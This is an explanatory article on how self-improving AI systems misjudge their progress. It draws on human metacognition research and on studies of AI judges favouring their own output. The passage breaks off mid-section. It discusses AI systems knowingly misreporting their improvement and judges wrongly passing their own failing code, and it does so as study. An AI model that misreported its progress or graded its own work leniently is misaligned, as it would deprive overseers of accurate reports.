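# How AI systems that direct their own improvement misjudge their progress

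## What does it mean for an AI system to misjudge its own improvement?

In self-directed improvement, an AI system makes some of the decisions about what to change in itself or its successor, how to change it, and which changes to keep. Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text and computer code. Improving the system can mean training the model further or editing the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model that turn its output into actions. Either way, the system has to judge its own answers, abilities and progress, and these self-assessments can be wrong. Psychologists have studied similar errors in human learners for decades, and much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from that research.

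As of late 2026, AI systems help with their own development but do not run it. The computer scientist John Thickstun told ABC News in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. By September 2026, Anthropic credited Claude with leading about a quarter of its model research and development under human supervision, and OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks under human direction. The laboratories disagree on what "recursive self-improvement" means. Some use the phrase for any AI feedback on improving a model, others only for a fully autonomous process. Wen's survey of the research, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concluded that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. Wen found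 no study that establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### One round of improvement

Take a coding assistant whose developers let it work on its own harness. It reads through its past failures and concludes that it does badly on tasks that span several files. It predicts that a written checklist would help, writes one, adds it to its own instructions, tries some tasks again and decides that the checklist worked. Then it either looks for another weakness or stops. Self-assessment enters at every step:

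| Step | What the system has to judge | What a wrong judgement does |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a weakness | What it does badly | Effort goes to a skill that was already sound |
| Choose a method | Which kind of change would help | It picks a method that achieves little |
| Make the change | Whether it carried out the plan correctly | A faulty change passes for the intended one |
| Assess the result | Whether it got better, and by how much | It reports a gain that is absent, or misses a real one |
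| Keep or discard | Whether the evidence is strong enough to act on | Bad changes stay and good ones go |
| Continue or stop | How much there is left to gain | It stops too early, or spends effort for nothing |

Few systems make all six decisions. Developers often pick the weakness themselves or assess the result with tests that have known answers, so less depends on the system's self-assessment. The source of the development signal matters most. This signal is the score or verdict that the process uses to decide which changes to keep. It is a self-assessment if the coding assistant rates its own solutions, but mostly not if a program runs the code and counts the failures, although the assistant may still have chosen which tasks to run.

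A system deciding whether to keep or discard a change can make two kinds of error. It can keep a bad change, which then becomes part of the system that judges the next round. It can also discard a good one, and nobody is likely to notice the loss because the change leaves no trace. Wen names the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and independent validation as the central constraints on self-improvement loops.

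### Monitoring and control

Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking metacognition. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) introduced the division of it that most later work uses. It splits the mind's work into an object-level, where remembering or problem-solving happens, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back, which starts, continues, changes or ends what the object-level is doing. The paper compares this to a telephone handset, where monitoring is listening and control is speaking. Speaking gives the speaker no information about the other end, so control requires a separate source of information about the object-level.

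The framework describes a student preparing for an examination as following a cycle much like the one in the table. The student sets a target level of mastery, studies an item, and judges how well they now know it. They move on if the judgement reaches the target. Otherwise, they give the item more time, pick a strategy, apply it, and judge again.

The weak point of the cycle is that it ends when the learner judges that the target has been reached, whether or not it has. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students had to keep studying each item until they were sure of recalling it without fail. They later recalled 49%. If the students followed the instruction, their control worked correctly and the error was in the monitoring it relied on. However, each item got only one period of study, and Nelson and Narens left open how much motivation affected the result. *Self-regulated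 Learning*, by Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell, describes all learning as a series of such assessments and decisions, and concludes that people who misjudge whether they have learned something are typically overconfident.

*Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (Thiede, Anderson and Therriault, 2003) provides a sharper test by creating groups that differed in how well they judged their own understanding. Sixty-six students read six texts. One group wrote five keywords for each text after a delay, another wrote them straight after reading each text, and a third wrote none. All then rated their understanding, took a test, chose which texts to reread, and took a second test. The three groups did equally well on the first test, so writing keywords had not taught them more. But the delayed group's ratings matched their scores much better, and they chose to reread texts on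 which they had scored 27%, compared with 43% and 44% in the other groups. They reread no more texts than the others did. On the second test, they got 66% of the new questions and 69% of the repeated ones right, while the other groups scored between 51% and 56%.

Thiede and colleagues also explain why earlier studies had found so little benefit from accurate monitoring. In one of them, the experimenters had fixed the study time for every item, so the students could not use what they knew about their own learning. Similarly, an AI system whose developers make every decision loses little by misjudging itself, but the harm grows with each decision they hand over. Not every error does damage. A system that estimates a gain of eight points from a change that gained five will still be right to keep it. But if it estimates a gain of three points from a change that lost one, it will keep a change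 it should have rejected.

Researchers dispute whether language models have metacognition in the full human sense, and Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no agreed definition of the word for them. The usual starting point is still the loop of monitoring and control, and Tennison Liu and Mihaela van der Schaar have built a framework for self-improving agents around metacognition. There is also direct evidence that a model's confidence affects what it does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four possible answers and the option of declining. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal activity outsiders can inspect, they found the pattern that separates high-confidence from low-confidence questions and added it, or its opposite, while the model worked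 on new ones. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. It had learned nothing in between, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The shift in confidence itself accounted for about two thirds of the effect, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice accounted for about a quarter. Declining a quiz question is very different from discarding a change to one's own code, but as in the human experiment, disturbing the monitoring also disrupted the control.

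### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

A self-assessment can be wrong in more than one way, and the usual measures pick up different faults. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, among all answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. Their measure of the shortfall, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

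$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 at 60% and gets 60 right. The first bin has a gap of 0.20, the second has none, and each holds half the answers:

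$$\mathrm{ECE} = \tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.70-0.90| + \tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.60-0.60| = 0.10$$

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the actual rate of success. In this example it is 0.75 minus 0.65, or 0.10, the same as the calibration error. But the two measures can differ. If the model had got 80 right in the second bin, accuracy would have risen to 0.75 and overconfidence would have fallen to zero, because too much confidence in one bin would have offset too little in the other. The calibration error would have doubled to 0.20.

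Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as one half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example above contains 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, which make 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 of them and the two tie in 4,500, so AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or about 0.55. This model's confidence is therefore almost no help in deciding which of its answers to trust, even though its calibration error of 0.10 may sound tolerable.

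*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question, which results in a calibration error near zero but an AUROC of exactly 0.5. If that model directed its own improvement and tried ten changes, three of which helped, it would give each change a 30% chance of having helped. Those estimates would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't help it decide which three changes to keep.

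*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that the opposite combination is also possible. A system that gives 100% to its right answers and 99% to its wrong ones is wildly overconfident but separates them perfectly. This fault is easier to repair, because anyone who knows the pattern can read 99% as a wrong answer. That correction is impossible when a system gives 30% to every answer, because the number is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

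The standard repair works in just this way. A model gives each possible answer $k$ a raw score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities, the highest of which serves as its confidence. Guo and colleagues divide all the scores by one number first, the confidence temperature $T$:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With two options scoring 4 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives a confidence of 0.98 and a temperature of 4 gives 0.73. Any temperature above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the favoured answer. Developers choose the temperature using a separate set of questions with known answers. Guo and colleagues tested one classifier that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, and adjusting this single number cut its calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, though it still misclassified the same photographs. Kumaran and colleagues treat AUROC as unaffected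 because the adjustment keeps the confidences in the same order, although with more than two options the order can shift somewhat. Rescaling can therefore make a model look well calibrated without making it any better at spotting its own mistakes.

Real models show the same separation. *System Switch* (2026) compared fast decision models that should hand hard cases over to slower reasoning. Five of them had similar accuracy, between 54% and 60%, but their AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two most accurate had the least informative confidence. The best-calibrated models ranked in the middle on AUROC. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of reading a model's confidence. Their calibration errors were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. But their resolution, which measures how far success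 rates differ from one confidence level to another, was more than twice as high for consensus among the model's answers as for its stated confidence. That factor is rough because the pooled figures use different questions for each signal.

Different steps of the loop need different properties. Choosing which of several changes to keep requires discrimination, while a rule such as "stop when 95% sure" requires calibration, because it compares confidence with a fixed number. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's confidence before it starts on a problem, which estimates how often it would succeed, from its confidence afterwards, which concerns the one answer it produced. A system needs the first kind to find its weaknesses and the second to check its work, and being good at one does not guarantee being good at the other.

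### Misjudging and misreporting

Suppose the coding assistant states that its checklist raised its success rate by eight points, when the true gain is zero. If it estimated eight points, it misjudged its improvement but reported its estimate honestly. If it estimated zero, it knowingly made a false report. The report is honest if it matches the system's own estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. A system could even misreport its estimate and, by luck, state the true gain.

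One way to tell an honest misjudgment from a knowingly false report is to compare what a system says with another sign of its estimate, such as its internal probabilities or what it does next. A mismatch does not by itself establish dishonesty, because a model's words can differ from its internal state without anything resembling a decision to mislead. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews studies in which confidence computed from a model's output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. This may be because developers train models towards answers that people prefer, and people prefer answers that do not sound unsure. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence and output probabilities each capture part of a richer internal signal, and that each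 helps to predict when a model declines to answer. Showing that a system knowingly made a false report requires evidence that it had an accurate estimate, used it elsewhere, and stated something different.

Nelson and Narens compare a person's reports about their own mind to the view through a telescope, which a careful observer uses but checks for distortions. The comparison fits misjudgement well but not deliberate misreporting, because a telescope does not adapt to whoever is looking through it. Better feedback can correct a misjudgement, but it cannot stop a system that already has the right number from reporting a different one. A measurement that does not rely on the system's own report would reveal the missing eight points in either case, though it could not show on its own whether the system had misjudged its progress or deliberately misreported it.

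## Why do people mistake easy practice for lasting learning?

Nelson and Narens reported that students who study an item until they feel sure of it may still forget half of what they studied. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argued that people cannot read the strength of a memory directly and instead infer how well they have learned something from cues, such as how easy it seems, how familiar it feels and whether they can recall it now. Bjork and colleagues compare this to a speedometer, which works out a car's speed from how fast the wheels turn. The inference is usually good, but it fails if someone fits wheels of a different size.

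Most of the evidence comes from judgements of learning, which are learners' predictions of how well they will remember or perform something later. In a typical experiment, people study pairs of words such as "cow–milk". After each pair, they estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they will recall the second word when they see the first. A test then measures how many they recall.

Koriat sorts the cues behind these predictions into three classes. Intrinsic cues are properties of the material, such as how closely two words are related. Extrinsic cues are conditions of study, such as how often the learner has seen a pair. Mnemonic cues come from the learner's own experience, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind. People can reason deliberately from the first two ("I have studied this twice, so I should know it"), but mnemonic cues usually work through a feeling.

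A cue is valid if it varies with whatever determines success on the later test. Ease is often a valid cue, since Koriat (2008) showed that people remember easily learned items better, so it is reasonable to treat it as a good sign. Predictions go wrong when people rely on an invalid cue or, as *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* adds, when they neglect a valid one.

In Koriat's first experiment, 16 students studied a list of 50 Hebrew word pairs, took a test, and then repeated both steps with the same list. In the second round, their recall rose by 30 percentage points, but their predictions rose by only 16. Another 16 students received a new list the second time. Across both groups, recall was 29 points higher for easy pairs than for difficult ones, and predictions were 35 points higher. If the students had been basing their predictions on the strength of their memories, practice and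 difficulty should each have changed predictions about as much as recall. Instead, the students were sensitive to differences between pairs but discounted the effect of practice.

Students who repeated the list underestimated their overall score by about 5 points at first and by 18 after practice. But they got better at telling which pairs they would remember. The rank correlation between their predictions and recall, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect ordering, rose from 0.58 to 0.67. This improvement also appeared in the group with a new list, and Koriat attributed it to general experience with the task.

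### Quick answers and large type

Ease in practice is misleading when it reflects something other than what the later test will require. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) created this mismatch in *The Mismeasure of Memory* by giving 80 students 20 general-knowledge questions. The students pressed a key as soon as they had an answer, typed it, and predicted whether they could write it on a blank sheet 20 minutes later, without seeing the question again. The researchers divided each student's answers into four groups by speed, averaging from 2.8 seconds in the fastest group to 10.0 seconds in the slowest. Predicted recall fell from the fastest group to the slowest, while actual recall rose.

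Benjamin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difference between two kinds of memory. Answering a question draws on semantic memory, which holds general facts. Writing down one's earlier answers on a blank sheet draws on episodic memory, which holds particular events. A well-known fact comes to mind quickly, but a long search leaves a richer memory of the search. The students' speed was therefore a good sign of their general knowledge, but they used it to judge how they would do on a test of episodic memory.

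Bjork and colleagues later summarised the result as showing that the more confident people were of recalling an answer, the less likely they were to recall it. The item-by-item figures show a weaker result. Students tended to predict better recall for answers they gave quickly (a correlation of −0.35 between response time and predictions), but they recalled the slower answers slightly more often (0.13). The correlation between predictions and recall was −0.04, which means the predictions were useless for telling which answers the students would recall, but is too close to zero to count as a reversal.

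In a related pair of experiments that used the same kind of memory both times, 103 students saw lists of 13 words, recalled each list immediately, and tried to recall all the words again at the end. The words they produced first tended to be the last ones on the list, which were still in short-term memory. They later recalled 49% of the words from the first quarter of their output, compared with 60% to 62% from the other quarters. Yet they predicted they would recall 52% from the first quarter, about the same as from the next two, and only 42% from the last. Asking for predictions could alter learning, a possibility examined in *Judgments of learning as memory modifiers* (2015). Benjamin and colleagues checked for this by having some students make no predictions for half of their lists, and found no difference in recall.

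Even the appearance of a word can affect people's predictions of whether they will remember it. Rhodes and Castel (2008), in *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, showed 20 students words in 18-point or 48-point type. The students predicted that they would recall 49% of the small words and 61% of the large ones, but they recalled both equally well.

Rhodes and Castel then tried several ways of removing the illusion. It persisted after students took a test and studied a second list. In another experiment, students studied related and unrelated word pairs, and relatedness was a far better cue to recall than type size. The students used that cue, predicting they would recall 75% of related pairs and 26% of unrelated ones. They recalled 86% and 28%. But they still predicted about three points higher recall for large type. Even after an explicit warning that size does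 not affect memory, another 54 students predicted 48% recall for large words and 44% for small ones. Only 17 of them thought size had influenced their predictions, but the gap was nearly as large among the rest.

To test whether people simply match big words with big numbers, Rhodes and Castel asked students for the chance of forgetting each word, and the students gave the large words lower numbers. In the last experiment, half the words alternated between small and capital letters, as in "PiAnO", which made them hard to read at any size. Size no longer affected predictions for these words, but it still did for the normal ones. Rhodes and Castel concluded that large type raises predictions through fluency, the ease with which people read, recall or produce something.

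### Is it a feeling or a belief?

Other researchers dispute that conclusion. People may expect to remember large words better because the words feel easier to read, or simply because they believe that large words are more memorable. Blake and Castel (2018) treat the alternating capitals as the strong argument for fluency. However, Rhodes himself co-wrote a 2014 paper with Mueller, Dunlosky and Tauber that favoured beliefs. They found that people identified large and small words equally quickly, which suggests that large type is not easier to process. People who had only read a description of the experiment also expected participants to remember the large words better, though they had experienced no difference in ease themselves.

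The warning experiment is also evidence that beliefs play a role, because a warning can change what people think about type size but should not change how easily they read it. The gap was 12 points in the first experiment and under 4 after the warning. But it was also under 4 points when students studied related and unrelated pairs without a warning, so the warning may not account for the whole reduction.

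The effects of cues that people do not notice are harder to explain by their beliefs about memory, because nobody can apply a belief to a cue they did not perceive. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Narens and Nelson (1993), who presented answers too faintly or briefly to be consciously perceived. This raised people's predictions of their later recall but did not change the recall itself. Bjork and colleagues describe a similar result from Kelley and Lindsay (1993), who showed people possible answers before asking questions such as "What was Buffalo Bill's last name?" Seeing "Hickok" beforehand made people more confident in that answer, although the correct one is "Cody".

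People also fail to use beliefs that they certainly hold, such as the belief that studying helps them remember. Kornell, Rhodes and colleagues (2011), in *The Ease of Processing Heuristic and the Stability Bias*, asked participants to predict their recall of words that varied in type size, and told them which words they would get to study again. Type size affected the predictions but not recall, while further study greatly improved recall but barely affected the predictions. This is probably because learners can see a word's size while judging it but cannot yet experience a future study session.

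The evidence therefore supports a role for both feelings and beliefs, in proportions that depend on the cue. It does not support a general rule that large type misleads people about what they will remember. Later experiments found that large type improves memory slightly, so type size is a weak but useful cue. They also found that type size stops affecting predictions when people study longer sentences. Fluency can still affect predictions with richer material. Carpenter and colleagues found that students who watched a fluent lecture expected to remember much more than students who watched a halting one, and greatly overestimated how much they would remember.

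### Judging with the answer in view

A student reading a textbook sees each question with its answer, but an exam provides only the question. In *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, Koriat and Bjork (2005) call the resulting error foresight bias, in which people overestimate how well they will recall an answer because they can see it when they make the prediction. They compare it to an experiment by Newton (1990), who asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song and predict whether listeners would recognise it. The tappers, who knew the tune, predicted that listeners would recognise the song half the time, but listeners did so less than 3% of the time.

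Koriat and Bjork tested the idea with pairs of words that suggest each other unequally. Asked for the first word that comes to mind, 72% of people respond to "kittens" with "cats", but only 2% respond to "cats" with "kittens". The two words look just as closely related in either order. On a test, however, "kittens" is a much better prompt for "cats" than the other way round. Twenty students studied some pairs in the helpful order and others in the unhelpful one:

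| Type of pair | Predicted recall | Actual recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpful order (kittens–cats) | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| Unhelpful order (cats–kittens) | 75.7% | 60.3% |
| Unrelated words | 37.3% | 24.3% |

The students predicted their recall of the helpful pairs almost perfectly but overestimated their recall of the unhelpful ones by 15 points. Reversing the order changed their recall but hardly affected their predictions. Another experiment used pairs such as "bed–night", which seem related when seen together, though neither word usually brings the other to mind. Students overestimated their recall of these pairs too, but not of pairs whose first word commonly suggests the second.

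Seeing the answer does not always cause overconfidence. In another of the experiments, students' predictions averaged 61% and their recall 58%. They were too confident about unrelated pairs and not confident enough about strongly related ones. Koriat and Bjork had expected overconfidence about weakly related pairs too, but the difference was not statistically reliable. They stress that most judgements of learning are well calibrated. The bias appears when an answer seems obvious while it is visible but other answers compete with it once it is hidden. In a later paper, *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied* (2006), they reduced the bias by giving people experience of the test or delaying the predictions.

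### Performance during practice and lasting learning

Psychologists distinguish learning, a lasting change in ability, from performance, how well someone does during practice. The two can differ greatly. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Madigan and McCabe (1971), in which people studied lists of five word pairs and tried to recall one pair immediately after each list. They almost always recalled the fifth pair, but when they were tested again after 50 lists, they recalled almost none of the fifth pairs. Recall of the first pairs fell only from about 40% to about 28%. Anyone judging by the immediate test would have wrongly expected people to remember the fifth pairs better than the first.

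The same reversal can occur between methods of study. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students read two short passages. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down what they could remember of the other, without feedback. Students who took the final test five minutes later recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had tested themselves on. Those who took it a week later recalled 42% of the reread passage and 56% of the self-tested one.

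A second experiment added the students' own predictions. Each of 180 students learned one passage over four periods, by one of three methods. They then rated how well they would remember it in a week, from 1 (not very well) to 7 (very well). Half took the final test after five minutes and the other half after a week:

| Method | Average readings | Rating | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
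|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four periods of study | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three periods of study, one test | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One period of study, three tests | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The ratings follow the order of the five-minute results, although the question was about the following week. A student who chose a method by its results on a quick test would have picked the one that produced the least lasting learning. Rereading is also the method students most often report using in the surveys reviewed in *Metamemory and Education* (Soderstrom, Yue and Bjork, 2015).

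The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first that testing itself helped. Its tests lasted ten minutes and its study periods only five, so students who took more tests also spent longer on the passage, whereas the first experiment gave both methods equal time. In the second experiment, the difference a week later between students who had taken one test and those who had taken three was also too small to be statistically reliable. Seeing the text again cannot explain the benefit of testing in either experiment, because students who reread saw the whole passage again, while students who took a test saw only what they could recall.

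People mistake easy practice for lasting learning partly because they leave forgetting out of their predictions. Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004) told people to expect a test immediately, a day later or a week later, and they predicted the same recall in each case. Those expecting to wait a week predicted that they would recall over 50%, but they recalled less than 20%. They did know that memories fade. Bjork and colleagues note that predictions varied with the delay once the researchers drew attention to forgetting.

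Trying both methods does not necessarily correct the error either. Bjork and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed people paintings by 12 artists. Some artists' paintings were shown one after another, in blocks, and the rest were mixed together. Participants then had to identify the artists of paintings they had not seen. They did better with the artists whose work they had seen mixed, yet most of the 120 participants judged that blocks had worked better.

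The likely reason is that blocks make the task feel easier. People still remember the previous painting by the same artist, so they easily notice the similarities. Mixing makes those similarities harder to notice but draws attention to the differences between artists, which the test requires people to recognize. Several later studies found the same mistaken preference. Kornell (2009) compared spaced study, in which time or other material separates repeated sessions on the same item, with massed study, which puts the repetitions close together. In his experiments, 90% of participants performed better after spaced study, but 72% said that massed study had been more effective.

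### When difficulty helps and when it does not

Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that lower performance during practice but improve long-term learning. They include spacing study sessions, mixing topics, testing oneself, producing an answer before seeing it and varying the conditions of practice. Bjork and colleagues attribute the benefits to the mental work these conditions require. For instance, recalling something strengthens the memory more than rereading it, but most or all of that benefit disappears if the recall is too easy.

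Even a wrong guess can help people learn. In one set of experiments, people saw a word such as "whale", spent eight seconds guessing which word went with it, and then studied the correct pair, "whale–mammal", for five seconds. They later recalled the pair better than people who had studied it for the full 13 seconds, even when they had guessed wrong. Participants still chose plain study when Huelser and Metcalfe (2012) asked them afterwards which method had helped more, although they had recalled more pairs after guessing.

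But some difficulties slow learners down without helping them learn. Unrelated word pairs are harder to learn than related ones, and the students in Rhodes and Castel's experiment remembered far fewer of them. Elizabeth and Robert Bjork add that a difficulty becomes undesirable if the learner lacks the knowledge or skill to overcome it. The timing of the test also matters. Rereading was the better choice for students who faced a test in five minutes.

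The benefits of making practice harder can be uncertain, as research on hard-to-read type shows. Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan (2011) reported that students learned more when their teachers' slides and handouts used less readable fonts. Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018) combined the results of many experiments on hard-to-read text and found no overall benefit for remembering the material or applying it to new problems, although readers judged that they had learned less from it. Mixed practice has a better record, but its effect depends on the material. Brunmair and Richter (2019) combined studies of mixed practice and found a clear advantage for learning to recognise painters' styles, but a disadvantage for learning from lists of words.

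Effort is therefore an ambiguous cue. Kirk-Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, propose that learners take the effort a method requires as evidence that it is not working, and so avoid methods that would help them. Koriat (2015), in *Knowing by Doing*, finds that people interpret effort differently depending on its source. Their confidence falls with effort when an item is hard, but rises with effort when they choose to work harder on an item because it matters more to them. Treating all struggle as a sign of progress would also be unreliable, and a learner who did so would still need a later test to find out which difficulties had helped them learn.

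## Do AI systems mistake familiar output for good output?

People often think they have learned something because it is easy to read or recall. A language model would make a similar mistake if it gave higher marks to the kind of text it tends to write. Researchers look for this error in model judges, language models that score answers or pick the better of two. A self-improving system relies on such a judge whenever it compares outputs without an answer key. A bias towards familiar text would lead the system to favour changes that preserve what it already does.

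### Predictability in place of ease

Ease of reading has no direct counterpart in a language model, but predictability comes close. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how well those probabilities anticipated a whole text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

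Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. If the model assigns every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. In a four-token text, lowering one of those probabilities to 0.01 raises the perplexity to 5.3. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because the model mostly picks tokens to which it assigns high probability.

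Perplexity differs from the feeling of ease that people get from fluent text. An observer calculates it from the model's probabilities, and a low value may not affect how the model judges the text. People also read fluent text faster, whereas a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for a predictable token as for a surprising one. But predictability, like ease, can be a valid cue to quality. Garbled sentences and broken code are usually improbable, so a judge that favoured predictable text would often be right. It would be wrong when a common mistake is more predictable than the correct answer.

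### The case for familiarity

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposed that this comes from familiarity, because models judging text favour what is predictable to them, including their own output.

Researchers used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models, and had eight of those models judge the same pairs. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94%) when they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of 278 (42%) when they preferred the other model's. In one of the latter cases, a user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer began by explaining that it could not see physical objects, while the older GPT-3.5 simply gave the list. People preferred the plain list, as did GPT-3.5,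 but GPT-4 chose its own answer.

The gap between the two rates was 0.52, the largest among the eight judges. Two others showed a clear bias, and three undervalued their own answers. But this gap can't be attributed to self-preference alone, because an unrelated judge might have favoured GPT-4's answers just as strongly for their length or style.

To test the explanation, Wataoka and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, which they could do for six of the judges. Most of the six tended to choose the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. Four of the six also chose their own answers about as often as other answers with the same advantage in predictability. This is what one would expect if judges favored their own answers only because those answers were familiar.

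The evidence is correlational, though, and predictable answers may differ from unpredictable ones in other ways that judges reward. The researchers could not test the explanation on GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because its probabilities were not available. They later found the same link with perplexity in newer Llama models from Meta, but had no human ratings of those models' own answers.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a weaker connection between predictability and preference in a judge that compared answers in different languages. The correlation between the judge's preferences and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which would account for 9% to 16% of the variation in a linear model. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

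### Bias or a better answer?

A model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that simply comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers and those of others confuses bias with quality, so they use separate "gold" judgements as a stand-in for quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) found that stronger models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. But when their answers were wrong, stronger models favoured them more than weaker models did.

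Even that may not be self-preference. If a model gets a question wrong, it may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the author. They first measured how likely a judge was to choose its own inferior answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again:

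$$d(x) = P_{\text{own}}(x) - P_{\text{other}}(x)$$

Here $P_{\text{own}}(x)$ is the probability that the judge votes for its own inferior answer to question $x$ over a better one, and $P_{\text{other}}(x)$ is the probability that it votes for the other model's inferior answer over the same better one. Only the difference, $d(x)$, counts as self-preference.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers to mathematics problems with an average probability of 54.1%. The difference after the swap was 20.0 points, based on only 20 problems. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 30.6% and −5.1 points, so it was slightly more likely to vote for other models' mistakes than for its own.

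Across 16 models and nine sets of questions, Roytburg and colleagues attributed 89.6% of the measured self-preference to poor judging in general. About half of the earlier results they re-examined were no longer statistically significant. More of the bias remained on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and larger models still tended to show more of it.

A judge's own text is usually more familiar to it, meaning more predictable, than another model's. In this experiment, judges in many cases did not choose their own mistakes much more often than other models' mistakes, which suggests that predictability did not strongly influence their votes. But models trained on similar data write alike, so the other models' answers may have been almost as predictable.

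Some newer models strongly favor their own output even when there is little room for taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and compared their verdicts with the actual results. Eight of the models were significantly more likely to pass their own failing code than failing code by unrelated models. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code on 128 of the 337 tests it had failed, or 38%, compared with an average of 1.9% for code by unrelated models.

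Part of that twentyfold gap arises because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only tests that both GPT-5 and a similarly capable model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's. On medical conversations, where a majority vote of five models stood in for the right verdict, GPT-5 again favoured itself, but two Llama models judged their own answers more harshly than others'.

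Pombal and colleagues also checked whether predictability could explain the bias in nine judges whose probabilities they could read. They divided the outputs into four groups by perplexity. Within the most predictable group, the judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failing code as other models' failing code. If familiarity alone explained the bias, that ratio should have been close to 1, unless the judges' own code was still more predictable than the rest of the group. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs for reliable estimates.

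The bias depended more clearly on recognition. The ratio for a judge's own code was 1.88 when the judge identified the code as its own and 0.72 when it did not. A judge might recognise its own code partly because the code is predictable, so familiarity could still contribute indirectly.

### The same answer from a different speaker

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates authorship from wording more directly, by keeping the answer the same and changing who appears to have given it. The researchers tested six models with public weights: a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Chat models process a conversation as a series of messages labelled as coming from the user or the assistant. The researchers put an answer either in the assistant's reply, as if the model had given it, or in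 the user's message, and then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

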